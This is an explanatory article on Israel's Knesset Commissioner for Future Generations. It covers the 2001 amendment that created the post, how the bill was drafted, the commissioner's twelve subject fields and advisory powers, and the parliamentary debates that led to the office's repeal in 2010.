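# Israel's Knesset Commissioner for Future Generations: The 2001 Founding Law and Its Mandate

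## Who proposed the law, and why?

The Knesset Commissioner for Future Generations was an officer of Israel's parliament who examined bills for their effects on people not yet born and gave members an opinion on them. The Knesset created the post on 19 March 2001 by passing Amendment 14 to the Knesset Law. Section 31 of the amendment, *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), provided for a commissioner who would bring parliament data and expert opinions on matters of "particular relevance for future generations". The commissioner's office and staff were usually called the Commission. Shlomo Shoham, a jurist, was the only person to hold the post. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) dates his single term from 2001 to 2006. Parliament repealed the whole chapter on the commissioner in 2010.

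### An ordinary law about parliament

Either the government or members of parliament can propose a bill in the Knesset. A bill proposed by members is called a private member's bill, and it must first pass an extra stage, the preliminary reading, in which the full Knesset in effect votes on whether the idea deserves more work. If it passes, a committee prepares a proper text, which appears in the official series of bills with notes explaining its purpose. The bill then has a first reading, returns to committee, and has its second and third readings, in which members vote on the separate sections and then on the whole. The Commission's own brochure, the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations*, has a flow chart of this process. A committee therefore handles a private member's bill twice, which has led to at least one wrong date in the record.

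The new post was added to the Knesset Law, an ordinary 1994 statute on parliament's internal workings, including its committees, the opposition, the Speaker and the Speaker's deputies. Only months before Amendment 14, parliament had used the same statute to define the job of its own legal adviser, in the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 10) (היועץ המשפטי לכנסת), התשס"א-2000* (2000). That adviser counsels the Speaker, watches over the propriety of the legislative process and represents parliament in court. Chapter 7 of the statute covers the legal adviser, and chapter 8 covers the commissioner.

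The commissioner never had constitutional standing, because the post was created by an amendment to the Knesset Law of 1994, an ordinary statute. Israel has no single written constitution but a set of Basic Laws with constitutional rank, and some accounts wrongly trace the post to one of them, Basic Law: The Knesset. *נציבות הדורות הבאים* ("The Commission for Future Generations"), a position paper on reviving the post by Lior Akerman and Hadar Garma of Reichman University, attributes it to Amendment 44 of the Basic Law, although the paper's background section correctly names an amendment to the Knesset Law. The opening line of that amendment, Amendment 14, inserts the new chapter after section 29 of the Knesset Law, and section 35 of the same text cites Basic Law: The Knesset as a separate statute.

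### Six members of one party

The law began as bill P/1236 (P for "private"), titled the Commission for Future Generations Bill, 2000. Its initiators were Yosef Lapid, Victor Brailovsky, Eliezer Sandberg, Yehudit Naot, Avraham Poraz and Yosef Paritzky, who made up the entire parliamentary group of Shinui, a secular liberal party that had won six seats in the 1999 election. Lapid, a former journalist who led the party, was the bill's main proponent. He was an ordinary member of the Knesset in 2000 and 2001, so he had to submit it as a private member's bill. He became justice minister only in 2003, although he is described in the explanatory notes to a later bill as holding that post at the time.

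The bill took most of a year to pass. Its preliminary reading must have come before the summer of 2000, because by then the bill was already with the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee. On 31 July 2000, at its second session on the subject, the committee approved a text for the first reading. The official series published that text with its explanatory notes on 30 October 2000 (number 2927, page 46). The bill had its first reading on 21 November and then returned to the committee. The committee's final version for the second and third readings is dated 12 March 2001, and the bill became law a week later.

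According to the Knesset's brochure, Lapid presented the bill to parliament in October 2000. That cannot be right, since the committee had voted on it three months earlier. The most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the brochure mistook the date the bill was published for the date it was presented.

Amnon Rubinstein, who chaired the Constitution Committee, closed the July session by saying that the bill would reach the winter session if there was still a Knesset. The Knesset was still sitting that winter, but the government changed before the bill passed. The printed law carries the name of Ariel Sharon as prime minister; he had defeated Ehud Barak that February.

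### Blind spots and short horizons

Two worries lay behind the law. Legislators cannot foresee everything their laws will do, and they have little reason to try very hard.

The fullest written statement of the reasons for having a commissioner came twenty years after the law. In December 2021 five members of parliament, among them Gaby Lasky and Alon Tal, tabled a bill to bring the post back, the Knesset's *הצעת חוק נציבות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ב–2021* (2021). Its explanatory notes give two reasons. The first is that laws can have unforeseen and sometimes harmful results, which are hard to predict a few years ahead, harder over a generation or more, and harder still in a society that technology is changing fast. The second is that politicians tend to solve the immediate problems pressing on their voters and hope that matters will sort themselves out in the long run, leaving another government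 and another Knesset to deal with them if they do not. The notes give as examples polluted soil and air, damage to pension funds, genetic engineering and the effects of new technology.

These notes are probably some guide to the thinking behind the law in 2000. The 2021 bill has the same title as Lapid's original, and its concern with genetic engineering matches the "genetics" in the list of subjects that Lapid read out to the committee in July 2000. It may well be based on his text. But it was written after the Commission had come and gone, when other countries had set up similar bodies, so the notes' opening paragraph on worldwide concern for future generations may reflect the views of 2021 more than Lapid's.

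Evidence from closer to the event supports the same conclusion, at least on the first worry. In a Knesset brochure written while Shoham was in office, the Commission described the law's basic idea as a body inside parliament that would view legislation as a whole and watch for harm to the needs and rights of future generations. The Commission thought such a body mattered even more in a country facing "serious issues concerning its very survival", because those issues also shape legislation. Shoham was still making this argument at a November 2010 hearing on the repeal, recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 127 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2010). He said that a state occupied with survival has a blind spot that its parliament can hardly overcome in day-to-day work, and that somebody has to point out what members missed in the rush.

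At the same hearing Dov Khenin, a Knesset member with a long record on environmental law, described the second worry more generally. He said modern political systems have a structural fault that keeps them from giving long-term considerations their proper weight. He attributed this to electoral considerations, which he called legitimate and fundamental to the system, rather than to bad faith. He had just seen the same problem at the Copenhagen climate conference, where governments failed to take decisions that everyone agreed in principle were important. He thought the fault was worse in Israel, which is small and crowded and has more than its share of urgent problems, and he read the 2001 law as the Knesset's attempt to address it. Khenin was not a member when the law passed, so this is his interpretation rather than a recollection.

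The two worries call for somewhat different remedies. If members merely lacked information, a good research service would be enough. Khenin made this distinction himself, saying that parliament's Research and Information Center supplies members with facts, whereas the commissioner was there to present a point of view. Only the second worry really explains why the law created an officer to speak up for people without a vote.

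Moshe Gafni, an ultra-Orthodox member and one of the two sponsors of the repeal, told the 2010 hearing that he had voted against the founding law. He objected partly to the Hebrew word for commissioner, *netziv*, which was also the title of the British High Commissioner who governed the country before independence. Gafni said that as a native of Tel Aviv he had disliked the name from the start. His more serious objection was that elected members already had to reckon with parliament's legal advisers, the State Comptroller (Israel's public auditor) and the High Court, and he thought another oversight body would diminish them further. He believed members should consider future generations themselves when making any law.

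That is a fair answer to the charge of ignorance, since members can learn to look further ahead. It is a weaker answer to the charge about incentives. If voters reward members for attending to immediate problems, then members who think of the distant future act against their own interest, and Gafni did not explain why they would do so.

### From public corporation to officer of parliament

When the committee that prepared the law met on 31 July 2000, Rubinstein opened by recalling that nobody had disagreed about the principles at the previous session, according to the minutes (the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 159 מישיבת ועדת החוקה חוק ומשפט*, 2000). The disagreement was over technique and which body should do the work, so he had asked Lapid, the Justice Ministry and the committee's legal adviser to come back with an agreed text, and they had. Lapid thanked the ministry's lawyers warmly and said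 that without them the sponsors would never have reached a version that was both accepted and, in his word, complicated.

The kind of body proposed had changed. The earlier design was a public corporation, a separate legal entity set up by statute, outside both the ministries and parliament. Yulia Meroz-Alberton, of the Treasury's budget division, told the committee that the government had first decided to take no position on the bill, but that the finance minister had then lodged an appeal, which still stood. Sigal Kogut of the Justice Ministry replied that the appeal had been directed at the public corporation. Meroz-Alberton agreed that the text was different now, but said the money would come out of the Knesset's budget, which parliament sets independently of the government.

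It is unclear whether she meant this as a concession or a complaint. Moving the post into parliament removed the feature that, according to Kogut, the minister had objected to, but it also gave the Treasury less say over the spending. Nobody at the session announced that the minister had withdrawn the appeal, or seemed to think the bill had to wait for it.

The new design also explains why a bill that began as a free-standing law became a chapter of the Knesset Law. It had already changed form by the July session, since Rubinstein noted there that the title still lacked its amendment number. The text then had eleven sections, numbered 17 to 27, while the enacted chapter has nineteen, numbered 30 to 48. The numbering changed because the legal adviser's chapter had meanwhile taken the numbers from 17 onwards, but the eight extra sections show that the drafters still had much to do after the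 first reading.

The participants also disagreed about the cost. Meroz-Alberton gave the budget division's estimate as several million shekels a year. Rubinstein put this as two to ten million, and Lapid protested that such a figure would scare off everyone who supported the law. His side had estimated about one million. Rubinstein proposed writing "between one and two million", and the discussion moved on. No one specified what staff or premises any of these sums would pay for, so the agreed figure looks more like a compromise than a forecast.

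Rubinstein was not very worried about the bill's cost. While writing an article on private members' bills, he had found that even countries with strict limits on them distinguish laws whose main purpose is to spend money from laws that merely cost something to carry out. In England, he said, a law that required one additional official would not need the finance minister's consent. The cost of private members' bills was a sore subject at the time. Rubinstein recalled that Benjamin Netanyahu, as prime minister, had telephoned him to complain that parliament would pass a budget and the next day it would grow by 30 per cent. The million or two at stake here was small by comparison. Because it would come from parliament's own budget, Dorit Vag, the committee's director, had notified the Speaker's office, but she had heard nothing back. Lapid assured her that the Speaker was among the bill's enthusiastic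 supporters.

The committee went through the sections one by one, bargained briefly over the list of subjects the commissioner would cover, and approved the bill unanimously, though the Knesset's minutes list only two members of parliament as present, Rubinstein and Lapid. The session lasted from ten o'clock to a quarter past.

The committee's legal adviser, Shlomo Shoham, who would become the first and only commissioner, was also present. The Knesset's brochure describes him as a judge who had specialised in the legislative process while he was legal adviser, and in 2010 he estimated that he had spent eleven years of his life in the Knesset building. Even Gafni, who wanted to abolish the post, called him a serious and able man and an excellent legal adviser.

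Shoham may have drafted the law that created his own future job, since Rubinstein instructed the legal adviser to help settle the text. But Lapid used the feminine form when he thanked "our legal adviser" for her part in the drafting, so either a colleague of Shoham's did the work or the stenographer made a mistake in the transcript, which is labelled "uncorrected". Shoham certainly questioned the draft's wording that morning. It covered matters that had an effect on future generations "prima facie", and he thought a commissioner who had decided there was an effect did not need that qualification. Rubinstein preferred to keep it as a mark of the commissioner's discretion, but the enacted law omits it.

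## Which subjects did the law cover?

Section 30 of Amendment 14, the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14)* (2001), defines a matter of "particular relevance for future generations" as one that has significant consequences for future generations and belongs to one of twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology, and law. Most of what the commissioner could do depended on this definition, because he gave opinions, advice and recommendations only on matters that met it.

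A bill could meet one part of the test but not the other. A change to next term's school bus routes concerns education, which is one of the twelve fields, but will hardly matter to anyone born thirty years from now. A treaty that redraws the country's borders will matter a great deal to them, but foreign affairs is not on the list.

The section's last clause let the Constitution Committee add any other matter that it found to have significant consequences for future generations. The commissioner himself judged the consequences of bills in the twelve listed fields, since section 32 refers to bills in which he "found" particular relevance, but the committee would already have made that judgment for any matter it added. The committee could add a matter without a vote of the full Knesset, and the law set no procedure for doing so and no limit on the subject. Removing a field from the list would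 have required an amendment to the statute. The committee probably never used the clause, since Shoham still counted twelve fields in June 2003, a year and a half into the job, and gave the same number when he looked back in 2010.

### What the law left undefined

The word "significant" translates the Hebrew *nikeret*, which is closer to "noticeable" or "appreciable". The chapter gives no measure for it, such as a sum of money, a number of people affected or a span of years.

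The chapter also does not define "future generations". The phrase could mean only people not yet born, or it could include today's children, who will live with a law for longer than the members who pass it. Shoham's office seems to have read it in the wider sense, since it took up public libraries and special education, which immediately affected children already at school. The later bills to re-create the post chose the narrower sense. The 2021 bill defines future generations as those who will belong to the state's population at any time and have not yet been born. The Knesset's *הצעת חוק הגנה על זכויות הדורות הבאים, התשפ"ג–2023* (2023), a bill that Labour member Naama Lazimi tabled, has the same definition. Under it, a cut to school budgets would count only for its effect on pupils not yet born.

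Both bills also put the word "including" before the list of fields. This makes the fields examples, so what the office may take up depends only on the consequences. The 2001 list was closed, though the committee could add to it.

The final definition also lacks the words "prima facie", which Shoham and Rubinstein had disagreed about in July 2000. According to the Knesset minutes, Yehoshua Schoffman, the deputy attorney general, said the question was for the committee to decide, while Lapid thought the words would not change the result.

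Lapid was nearly right. Requiring a matter to have significant consequences sounds stricter than requiring it only to appear to have them. But section 32 relied on what the commissioner "found", so he still had the discretion Rubinstein wanted for him.

The unofficial English translation in the brochure of the Knesset Commission for Future Generations is softer than the Hebrew, with "may have significant consequences" where the original says "has". The translator worked from the committee's text of 12 March 2001, which may have contained a qualifying word that was removed in the last week before the law passed. A loose translation is more likely, since the same brochure gives the last field as "justice" in the statute and as "Law" in its own summary.

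### From eleven fields to twelve

The July draft covered eleven fields when Lapid read it out: the economy, demography, the environment, infrastructure, planning and building, quality of life, science, technology, genetics, education and health. Some had apparently been added that morning. Dorit Vag, the committee's director, had asked whether the members wanted to add education, housing and health. Rubinstein, the chairman, added education, health and the state of the economy because he expected them to make up 90 per cent of the commissioner's work. He did not add housing. If the draft lacked those three subjects until then, its sponsors had been thinking mainly of land, pollution and new technology.

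Lapid also told the committee that the Justice Ministry had not yet formed a view on the fields, and that the question could wait until after the first reading. By the time the bill became law, infrastructure and genetics had been removed from the list, and natural resources, development and law had been added.

Dropping infrastructure from the list made little practical difference. Shoham later intervened over a planning committee for national infrastructure and over the transfer of the railways to a separate company. Both matters could come under planning and building, the environment or the economy, just as genetics could come under science, health or technology. Of the new entries, development is the hardest to interpret. It might mean economic development or the building of towns, but it seems closer to research and development, because it appears beside science in the list and Shoham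 spoke of "science and development" as a pair.

The law listed specific subjects because some supporters did not want the commissioner's remit to be open-ended. Rubinstein told the committee that Yael Dayan, a Labour member, had made her support conditional on a list. Lapid agreed with her, since without one the commissioner could stray into political matters.

The law's list of twelve fields could keep the commissioner away from a topic such as border policy, but it was a weak guard against political controversy because some of the listed fields were themselves contentious. Demography is on the list, and few subjects are more political in Israel, where it bears on the balance between Jews and Arabs. Yariv Levin, who chaired the House Committee in 2010 and sponsored the repeal with Gafni, gave an example at the repeal hearing. He imagined a forecast that Bedouin communities would spread over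 a large area of the Negev desert unless the state decided where they could live. One member would welcome the prospect, he said, another would look for a compromise between living space and the landscape, and Levin himself might see a danger to the country's existence. Such a forecast would fall within demography and planning, both of which are on the list.

### Matters that distinctly concerned future generations

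In practice the test also covered far more than a small office could handle. Shoham said so when he presented his first annual report to a House Committee subcommittee on 18 June 2003, in a session recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 1 מישיבת ועדת המשנה של ועדת הכנסת* (2003). He said his main dilemma had always been what to take up. Anything parliament discussed could be tied to future generations, including every budget and social decision. He said the twelve fields did not narrow this much, because they covered most of the important subjects in society, and the economy by itself "says everything". Yet he was unsure whether social welfare belonged under quality of life, education or demography.

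His office therefore looked for matters that *distinctly* concerned future generations and, among those, preferred the ones where it had a chance of influencing the result. Section 30 requires neither condition, but with three half-time specialists for twelve fields, he had to be selective. He asked the subcommittee to discuss whether his policy was the right one.

The two members present, Inbal Gavrieli and the chairman, Omri Sharon, both of the governing Likud party, gave him different answers. Gavrieli agreed that everything discussed in the building could be linked to future generations. But she saw the environment as distinctive, almost a synonym for "future generations", because environmental damage is irreversible. She contrasted it with a recent fight over a law on integrating children with special needs into ordinary schools. If the law's supporters had lost that year, she said,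 they could have won in the next year's budget.

Sharon said that a "significant" effect is difficult to measure. It is easiest to measure for the environment, he said, because people can see the damage and experts can put exact numbers on it. Education, the character of a society and the relation between religion and state are harder to quantify, but he believed they have a much larger effect. He gave the public libraries law as an example that might look comic at first. The law helped decide whether children in remote towns would have books to read, and he ranked that above environmental questions, although he worked a good deal on those himself.

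Gavrieli's criterion is usable. Asking whether parliament could undo the harm later would have given a commissioner a reason to put one bill ahead of another, which the word "significant" does not. But the criterion fits the statute poorly, since section 30 lists education, health, the economy and the environment without ranking them and does not mention irreversibility. Her example is also less clear than she made it sound, because parliament can restore a budget the following year but cannot give a child back a year spent in the wrong school. Sharon's view is closer to the text, though he had no method for measuring what he thought mattered most.

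Shoham counted what he called external costs, which a decision creates but which do not appear in its budget. On the integration law, his office had argued that each child who dropped out of ordinary schooling into special education would cost 150,000 shekels a year, so the apparent saving would end up costing more. Gavrieli disliked this kind of argument and thought it lowered the value of the office. Shoham conceded the point. He regretted turning to money more and more, but members were easier to persuade when he told them that something would cost them more. The argument also had little to do with the unborn, since Shoham himself said that part of the cost would arrive "tomorrow morning".

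### The pension funds

The deficit in Israel's pension funds was the strongest argument for treating the economy as a matter for future generations. Such funds promise pensions based on forecasts of how long people will live, how much they will pay in and what the investments will earn. If the forecasts are too optimistic, the funds owe more than they have, and somebody has to make up the difference when the pensions fall due. The Commission's brochure attributed the deficit to "incorrect evaluations of future trends".

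Shoham put the debt at 137 billion shekels and told the subcommittee that the state had in effect taken this money from future generations. Today's children would have to pay their parents' pensions, and their own children would later have to do the same for them. The debt falls within a field listed in the law and, unlike the character of a society, can be measured in money. It also shifts a cost from current voters to people who cannot yet vote, which is the incentive problem the post was meant to address.

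He also argued against counting only nature. A richer generation might be able to buy more desalinated water, he said, while a poorer one could afford less water and less clean air. So a debt passed down today also reduces what later people can do about environmental damage. Gavrieli could have replied that the loss of a coral reef is permanent, unlike a debt. That is true, but someone still has to repay the debt, and the longer parliament waits, the more that burden falls on younger people.

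Pensions fit the idea of future generations less clearly, because many of the children Shoham had in mind were already alive. Only their children would clearly meet the stricter definition in the later bills. His office still treated pensions as central. He sat on the steering committee for a new mandatory pension law, and at the 2010 hearing he said his office had begun the move in parliament to raise the retirement age. Raising it makes current workers bear more of the cost themselves.

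### Foreign affairs, defence and law

Foreign affairs and defence are not among the twelve fields, but no clause excludes them. The question came up at the repeal hearing on 23 November 2010, the day after parliament passed a law on holding a referendum before Israel gave up certain territory. Shoham told the hearing that the vote had enormous meaning for people not yet born. Rachel Adatto, a member from the Kadima party, asked whether his office would have intervened. According to the Knesset minutes, he said no, because this was plainly not what the law intended and foreign affairs and defence were not in it at all.

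That reading was cautious, because a bill on defence spending is also a bill about the economy, and moving an army base is also a planning decision. The commissioner could therefore have reached parts of both subjects through the fields he had, and the Constitution Committee could have added the rest. Nitzan Horowitz, who wanted to keep the post, seems to have thought that leaving both subjects out of the law's text was not enough. He pointed the committee to a proposal by environmental groups and the national students' union to expressly keep the office out of "distinctly" foreign and defence matters, and he hoped this would calm some of the fears.

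The list of subjects also included law, though its purpose there was unclear. Levin told Shoham that he understood the future implications of health, education or natural resources, but asked what "law" covered in practice. Shoham replied that his office had not worked on it. He said he could explain why it should be on the list, but that this was a matter for another lecture.

The 2003 hearing suggests one reason Shoham's office left the field of law alone. Using its mandate over "law" to the full would have made the office a rival to parliament's legal adviser. Shoham recalled at the hearing that parliament's legal department had feared his office would deal with legal questions. Sharon cut him off, saying the matter was over and it was a pity to bring it up. Shoham then explained that he took no position on whether laws were lawful.

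Listing "law" still had one practical effect, which was to let jurists qualify as commissioner. Section 37 required the commissioner to have an academic degree in one of the fields listed in section 30, and at least five years' professional experience in one of them. Shoham could meet both conditions through law after his years as a legal adviser. Law was not on the list that Lapid read out in July 2000, and it is unclear why the drafters included it.

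## What could the commissioner do about a bill, and could he stop one?

The commissioner could comment on a bill, ask for time to study it, and get a summary of his opinion in front of members before they voted. He could not stop it. Section 32 of Amendment 14, in the Knesset's Hebrew text, gave him five functions:

1. to give his opinion on bills before the Knesset in which he found particular relevance for future generations;
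2. to do the same for secondary legislation (regulations that ministers make under a statute) when it came to a Knesset committee for approval or consultation;
3. to submit reports with recommendations on such matters whenever he saw fit;
4. to advise members of the Knesset on them;
5. to report to the Knesset once a year on his own work.

All five amount to advice or reporting. The procedure for getting that advice to the people voting on a bill is in section 34.

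### The path of a bill

The Knesset secretariat had to send the commissioner every bill tabled, even those unlikely to pass, and there were many of them. The agenda in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 45 מישיבת ועדת הכנסת* (2006) lists a private member's bill numbered 1,629 at the end of October 2006, seven months after a general election.

The commissioner picked out the bills that met the test and told the Speaker, who told the chairs of the committees responsible for the bills' subjects. Each chair then had to invite him to the committee's discussion of the bill and coordinate the date with him, so that he had reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion.

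If the commissioner gave his opinion before the first reading, a summary went into the explanatory notes to the bill. If he gave it later, the summary went into an annex to the text that the committee sent to the plenum (the full Knesset) for the second and third readings. A committee handles a private member's bill twice, so he had two chances to comment on one. A government bill normally reaches a committee only after the first reading, so his opinion would usually have gone into the annex.

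Members who had never attended the committee could therefore read the gist of his opinion before voting. But Section 34 did not require the committee or the bill's sponsor to give reasons for rejecting it, and it set no penalty for a chair who failed to invite him.

According to the Knesset brochure on the Commission, a bill could go on to its final readings without a written opinion if the committee and the commissioner agreed on changes beforehand. This was probably the best result the commissioner could get, though the papers before the plenum would have contained no record of it. The brochure also states that his opinions had to be detailed, academic in character and based partly on comparative research. The statute has no such rule, so the office seems to have set this standard itself.

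The committees themselves sent the commissioner drafts of secondary legislation, except for matters that were confidential by law, and he notified them directly instead of going through the Speaker. As with bills, the chair had to invite him and allow reasonable time. The clause on summaries covers only bills, presumably because these regulations go no further than the committee.

The commissioner could also join any committee discussion, and needed the chair's consent only if the discussion was confidential by law. His reports with recommendations went to the committee responsible for the subject, which had to discuss them and could then send its own conclusions to the Knesset. The Knesset itself had to debate his annual report. The law set no deadline for either debate and did not require a vote.

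### Two committee meetings

In February 2002, when the Commission was a few months old, one of its lawyers, Nira Lamay, attended a meeting of the committee on the status of the child about a bill to make the government explain how its own bills would affect children's rights. According to the Knesset minutes, *פרוטוקול מספר 138 מישיבת הוועדה לקידום מעמד הילד* (2002), Lamay cited section 34(e) as the source of the Commission's right to give opinions and intervene in committee work. This was imprecise, because 34(e) covers only the chair's duty to invite the commissioner and allow him time. The right to give an opinion is in section 32, and the right to join a discussion is in 34(g).

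Lamay had come mainly to listen. When the chair, Tamar Gozansky, asked whether the Commission was volunteering to prepare the information on children, Lamay promised a fuller position later. Hilit Barak, the committee's legal adviser, pointed out that the commissioner already had a general mandate to do such work without waiting for a member to ask.

Shoham attended the Constitution Committee's meeting on 22 May 2003, according to the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 16 מישיבת ועדת החוקה, חוק ומשפט* (2003). The committee was discussing a proposal to change one of the Basic Laws so that a private member's bill costing more than five million shekels would need the votes of at least 55 of the 120 members, unless the government agreed to it. The proposal was part of an economic recovery plan that the Treasury wanted passed quickly, and Shoham said he had intervened in six parts of the plan.

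Michael Eitan, the committee chair, asked Shoham to explain the legal basis for his appearance and what powers he had. Shoham replied that he had notified the committee in writing of his intervention. He said that if he thought the bill needed a more thorough opinion, he could ask the chair for a reasonable time to prepare one, and the discussion would wait until he delivered it. He was not asking for that this time, so he went straight to his argument.

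He agreed that parliament should limit expensive private members' bills, but he wanted parliament to control the limit. He said Israel's public defender's office and freedom of information law had both begun with such bills, and that under the new rule ministers would have little reason to negotiate with members. He suggested that a panel of five senior members decide which bills should meet the stricter requirement. Eitan, who had been in the Knesset for twenty years, said the panel would turn into a "mafia". Shoham then proposed raising the cost threshold to 50 million shekels and reducing the number of votes required. Eitan said they would leave the question open, and the committee began reading the bill.

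Gideon Sa'ar, who chaired the governing coalition, and Yemima Mazuz of the Treasury also argued that uncontrolled spending was what really harmed future generations, and Eitan told Shoham that as commissioner he ought to support the bill. The argument was awkward for Shoham because his post existed to counter short-term politics, and members often used spending bills to please their voters. He replied that many of the bills at risk cost little and were mainly about values, and that the worst spending had come from other laws. The committee heard him at length but had no further obligation to him.

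### Reasonable time

The clause on reasonable time was the closest thing the commissioner had to a veto. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development calls delay perhaps the most significant of the Commission's powers. NCSDs, a website on national councils for sustainable development, reports in *National Commission for Future Generations* that the World Future Council, a foundation that campaigns for future generations, argued that the Commission had an informal veto over law-making. The page gives no evidence for this.

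A loose translation may be partly responsible. In the Knesset brochure's English version of section 34(e), committee chairs coordinate the date with the commissioner and allow reasonable time "at his discretion". Most readers would take "his" to mean the commissioner's, which would let him hold up a bill for months. But the Hebrew expressly leaves the length of time to the committee chair's discretion, depending on the matter. The World Future Council keeps a copy of the brochure on its website, so it may have relied on the translation. It may equally have had in mind the influence a commissioner gains when members want to avoid a delay.

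The chair could decide how much time to allow, but it had to be reasonable. Shoham told the Constitution Committee in 2003 that no dispute over what "reasonable" meant had yet reached the High Court, and that he hoped none would. Sa'ar objected that outsiders could not be allowed to run the legislative process. Eitan, who had once thought the post unnecessary, replied that Shoham had not yet held up any legislation, according to the Knesset minutes.

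Shoham later wrote that delaying a bill risked "drawing antagonism from all sides", in a passage that the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes. He said the office had rarely used its authority to do so, and then only behind the scenes.

That still left him some leverage. A week's delay hardly matters to most bills but matters a good deal to a budget package with a deadline, and a chair in a hurry might accept an amendment to resolve an objection. Such deals leave little record, so it is hard to know how often they happened. But he could not veto a bill, because the committee could approve it unchanged once the time allowed by the chair had run out.

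Shelly Yachimovich, a Labour member who wanted to keep the post, told the House Committee in October 2006 that its problems stemmed from a complete lack of authority. According to the Knesset minutes, she also said that nothing made the office's work part of the legislative process. She exaggerated, since committee chairs had to invite the commissioner and his summaries had to go to the plenum. But she was right that members could ignore him.

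At the repeal hearing in November 2010, Shoham was willing to give up the power to delay bills. He denied that the office delayed laws but acknowledged that people had complained about this, and according to the Knesset minutes he said he would have no problem with cancelling the clause. He said much the same about the duty to invite him, but he did not offer to give up the right to state a position. He was bargaining to save the office, so his concessions may not show how useful the clause had been to him in practice. The 2023 bill to re-create the post would have ruled out delay altogether.

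The statute does not support two other claims in the Knesset brochure: that the Commission has "the means to prevent such legislation", meaning laws that harm future generations, and that it has the authority to initiate bills. The first claim also conflicts with the brochure's own account of the procedure, in which the commissioner gets reasonable notice of a meeting and presents an opinion.

The claim that the commissioner could initiate bills has somewhat more support. He could recommend legislation in a report or help a member who wanted to propose a bill. He could do much of the work on a bill this way, but a member had to propose it. The brochure lists several bills he had chosen to advance. He also wanted a law to stop the government signing free-trade agreements before it had assessed their effects on sustainability. In May 2003 he told the Constitution Committee that even ministry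 officials came to him for help with private members' bills, because government bills were so hard to pass.

### Five years of opinions

At the 2010 hearing, Shoham gave the totals for his five years in office. The office had intervened in 273 matters, 93 of them bills. It had submitted 145 position papers and opinions and made 73 recommendations on legislation. The 93 bills come to about nineteen a year, a small fraction of what the secretariat must have sent him.

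These numbers measure how much the office produced. Shoham did not say how often members took its advice. In the same Knesset minutes, he said the office usually recommended changing a bill rather than rejecting it, with a law on Israel's coast as a possible exception.

The commissioner's main example of success in 2006 was the railways. He said his office had ensured that the assets of Israel Railways would go towards developing the railway, in a fight over 45 billion shekels. He also admitted that the office had failed to persuade Knesset members in other cases.

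David Azoulay, who chaired the Interior Committee, told the same 2006 meeting that he had hardly used the Commission, although he often used parliament's Research and Information Center. Dalia Itzik, then Speaker, said she had never received a paper from the Commission, according to the Knesset minutes. Neither remark contradicts Shoham's totals, since an opinion sent to one committee may not have reached members of others. But both suggest that the fourth function, advising individual members, had not become a regular part of parliamentary work.

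### Data or opinions

From early on, members had questioned the commissioner's right to an opinion. At the meeting in May 2003, Sa'ar called the whole idea of the post crazy, but said he meant no offence to Shoham. He said Shoham did not represent future generations any more than he himself did, and asked, "Why are you neutral and I'm not?" Shoham replied that he was a state employee with no party.

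In 2006 critics complained mostly about the office's cost and how little members used it. Itzik thought parliament's legal advisers and the Research and Information Center could do the work instead. Shoham answered that neither could, because a legal adviser may not take a position on the substance of a bill and the Center may not take positions at all. Reuven Rivlin, a former Speaker who had his own criticisms of the law, said the commissioner was meant to challenge members, not to help them.

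By November 2010 this had become central to the case for repeal. Levin agreed that members should have data on how their decisions would affect future generations, but he objected to an official making recommendations. He gave the example of a railway to Eilat, in the far south. He said researchers could tell members what the line might cost and how much freight it might carry, but whether to build it depended on each member's outlook and priorities, which voters had elected them to apply.

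He also did not think it was enough that members were free to reject the advice. He said he could argue with Horowitz as an equal, but he did not know how to argue with the oracle of Delphi. An ordinary adviser talks to a politician in private, and the politician then decides. The commissioner was a public figure whose authority gave his words weight, so a member who disagreed with him entered the public debate at a disadvantage.

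Gafni took the same side for a slightly different reason. According to the Knesset minutes, he liked the Research and Information Center because members could set the limits of its work, and he thought they could even ask it to take a position. So he accepted some expert opinions, but he wanted members to be the ones who asked for them. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development quotes an unnamed member whose complaint was closer to Levin's, that the Commission had confused providing facts with "determining morally what is good and what is bad".

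The defenders replied that the commissioner's advice was not binding. Khenin said members could decide against it and had done so. Horowitz said the office had no power to compel, decide, punish or audit. He compared it to the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister even though there is also a defence ministry. Shoham added that in five years he had not seen anyone use his opinions to attack members in the High Court.

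They also argued that the Research and Information Center could not replace the commissioner, because it was not allowed to make recommendations. Horowitz added that the center worked only on request, and that it described the present situation without examining a bill's consequences.

Much of this missed Levin's point. He accepted that he could vote as he liked, but was complaining about the commissioner's public standing. He was at least partly right about that, since an opinion that members could ignore without consequence would not have done much for people without a vote.

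Aharon Ariel Lavie, a researcher for the national students' union, gave a better answer. He said no research, including the Center's, is entirely free of positions. This is a serious problem for Levin, because anyone who forecasts the effects of a railway has to decide which costs to count and how far ahead to look. Naor Yerushalmi, head of an umbrella organisation of environmental groups, described a unit that Israeli military intelligence had set up after the 1973 war, unofficially named with an Aramaic phrase for arguing the opposite case. The unit gave an opinion on the same data everyone else had.

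Shoham did less well under questioning. He insisted that there was an enormous space between data and a political agenda, and that the commissioner belonged there. Levin said he could not see that space, and Shoham offered to explain it at a seminar. Shoham later said the attempt to abolish the office began after it supported long-term measures that hurt people with particular interests. Levin said this was exactly the problem, because Shoham assumed his own view was objective and good for everyone, and that his opponents had only short-term interests.

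Levin gave way on one complaint, that the Research and Information Center could not start work without a request. He strongly favoured letting it do so, and proposed that the committee consider widening its role before the bill's final readings. He would not let it make recommendations, although the commissioner's role under section 31 had included giving opinions as well as data from the start.

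## What information could the commissioner demand, and what protected the post?

Section 35 of the Knesset's 2001 amendment let the commissioner demand any information, document or report he needed for his work from bodies that the State Comptroller audits, and they had to hand it over. The demand did not have to relate to a pending bill, so he could also use the power when writing his own reports or advising a Knesset member.

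The section defines these bodies by referring to the first six paragraphs of section 9 of the State Comptroller Law of 1958. The Knesset brochure on the Commission describes them in English:

- government ministries
- local authorities
- state institutions and enterprises
- people and institutions that hold, manage or supervise state property other than under a contract
- enterprises, foundations and other bodies that the state manages wholly or partly
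- bodies that the Comptroller inspects under a law, a decision of parliament or an agreement with the government

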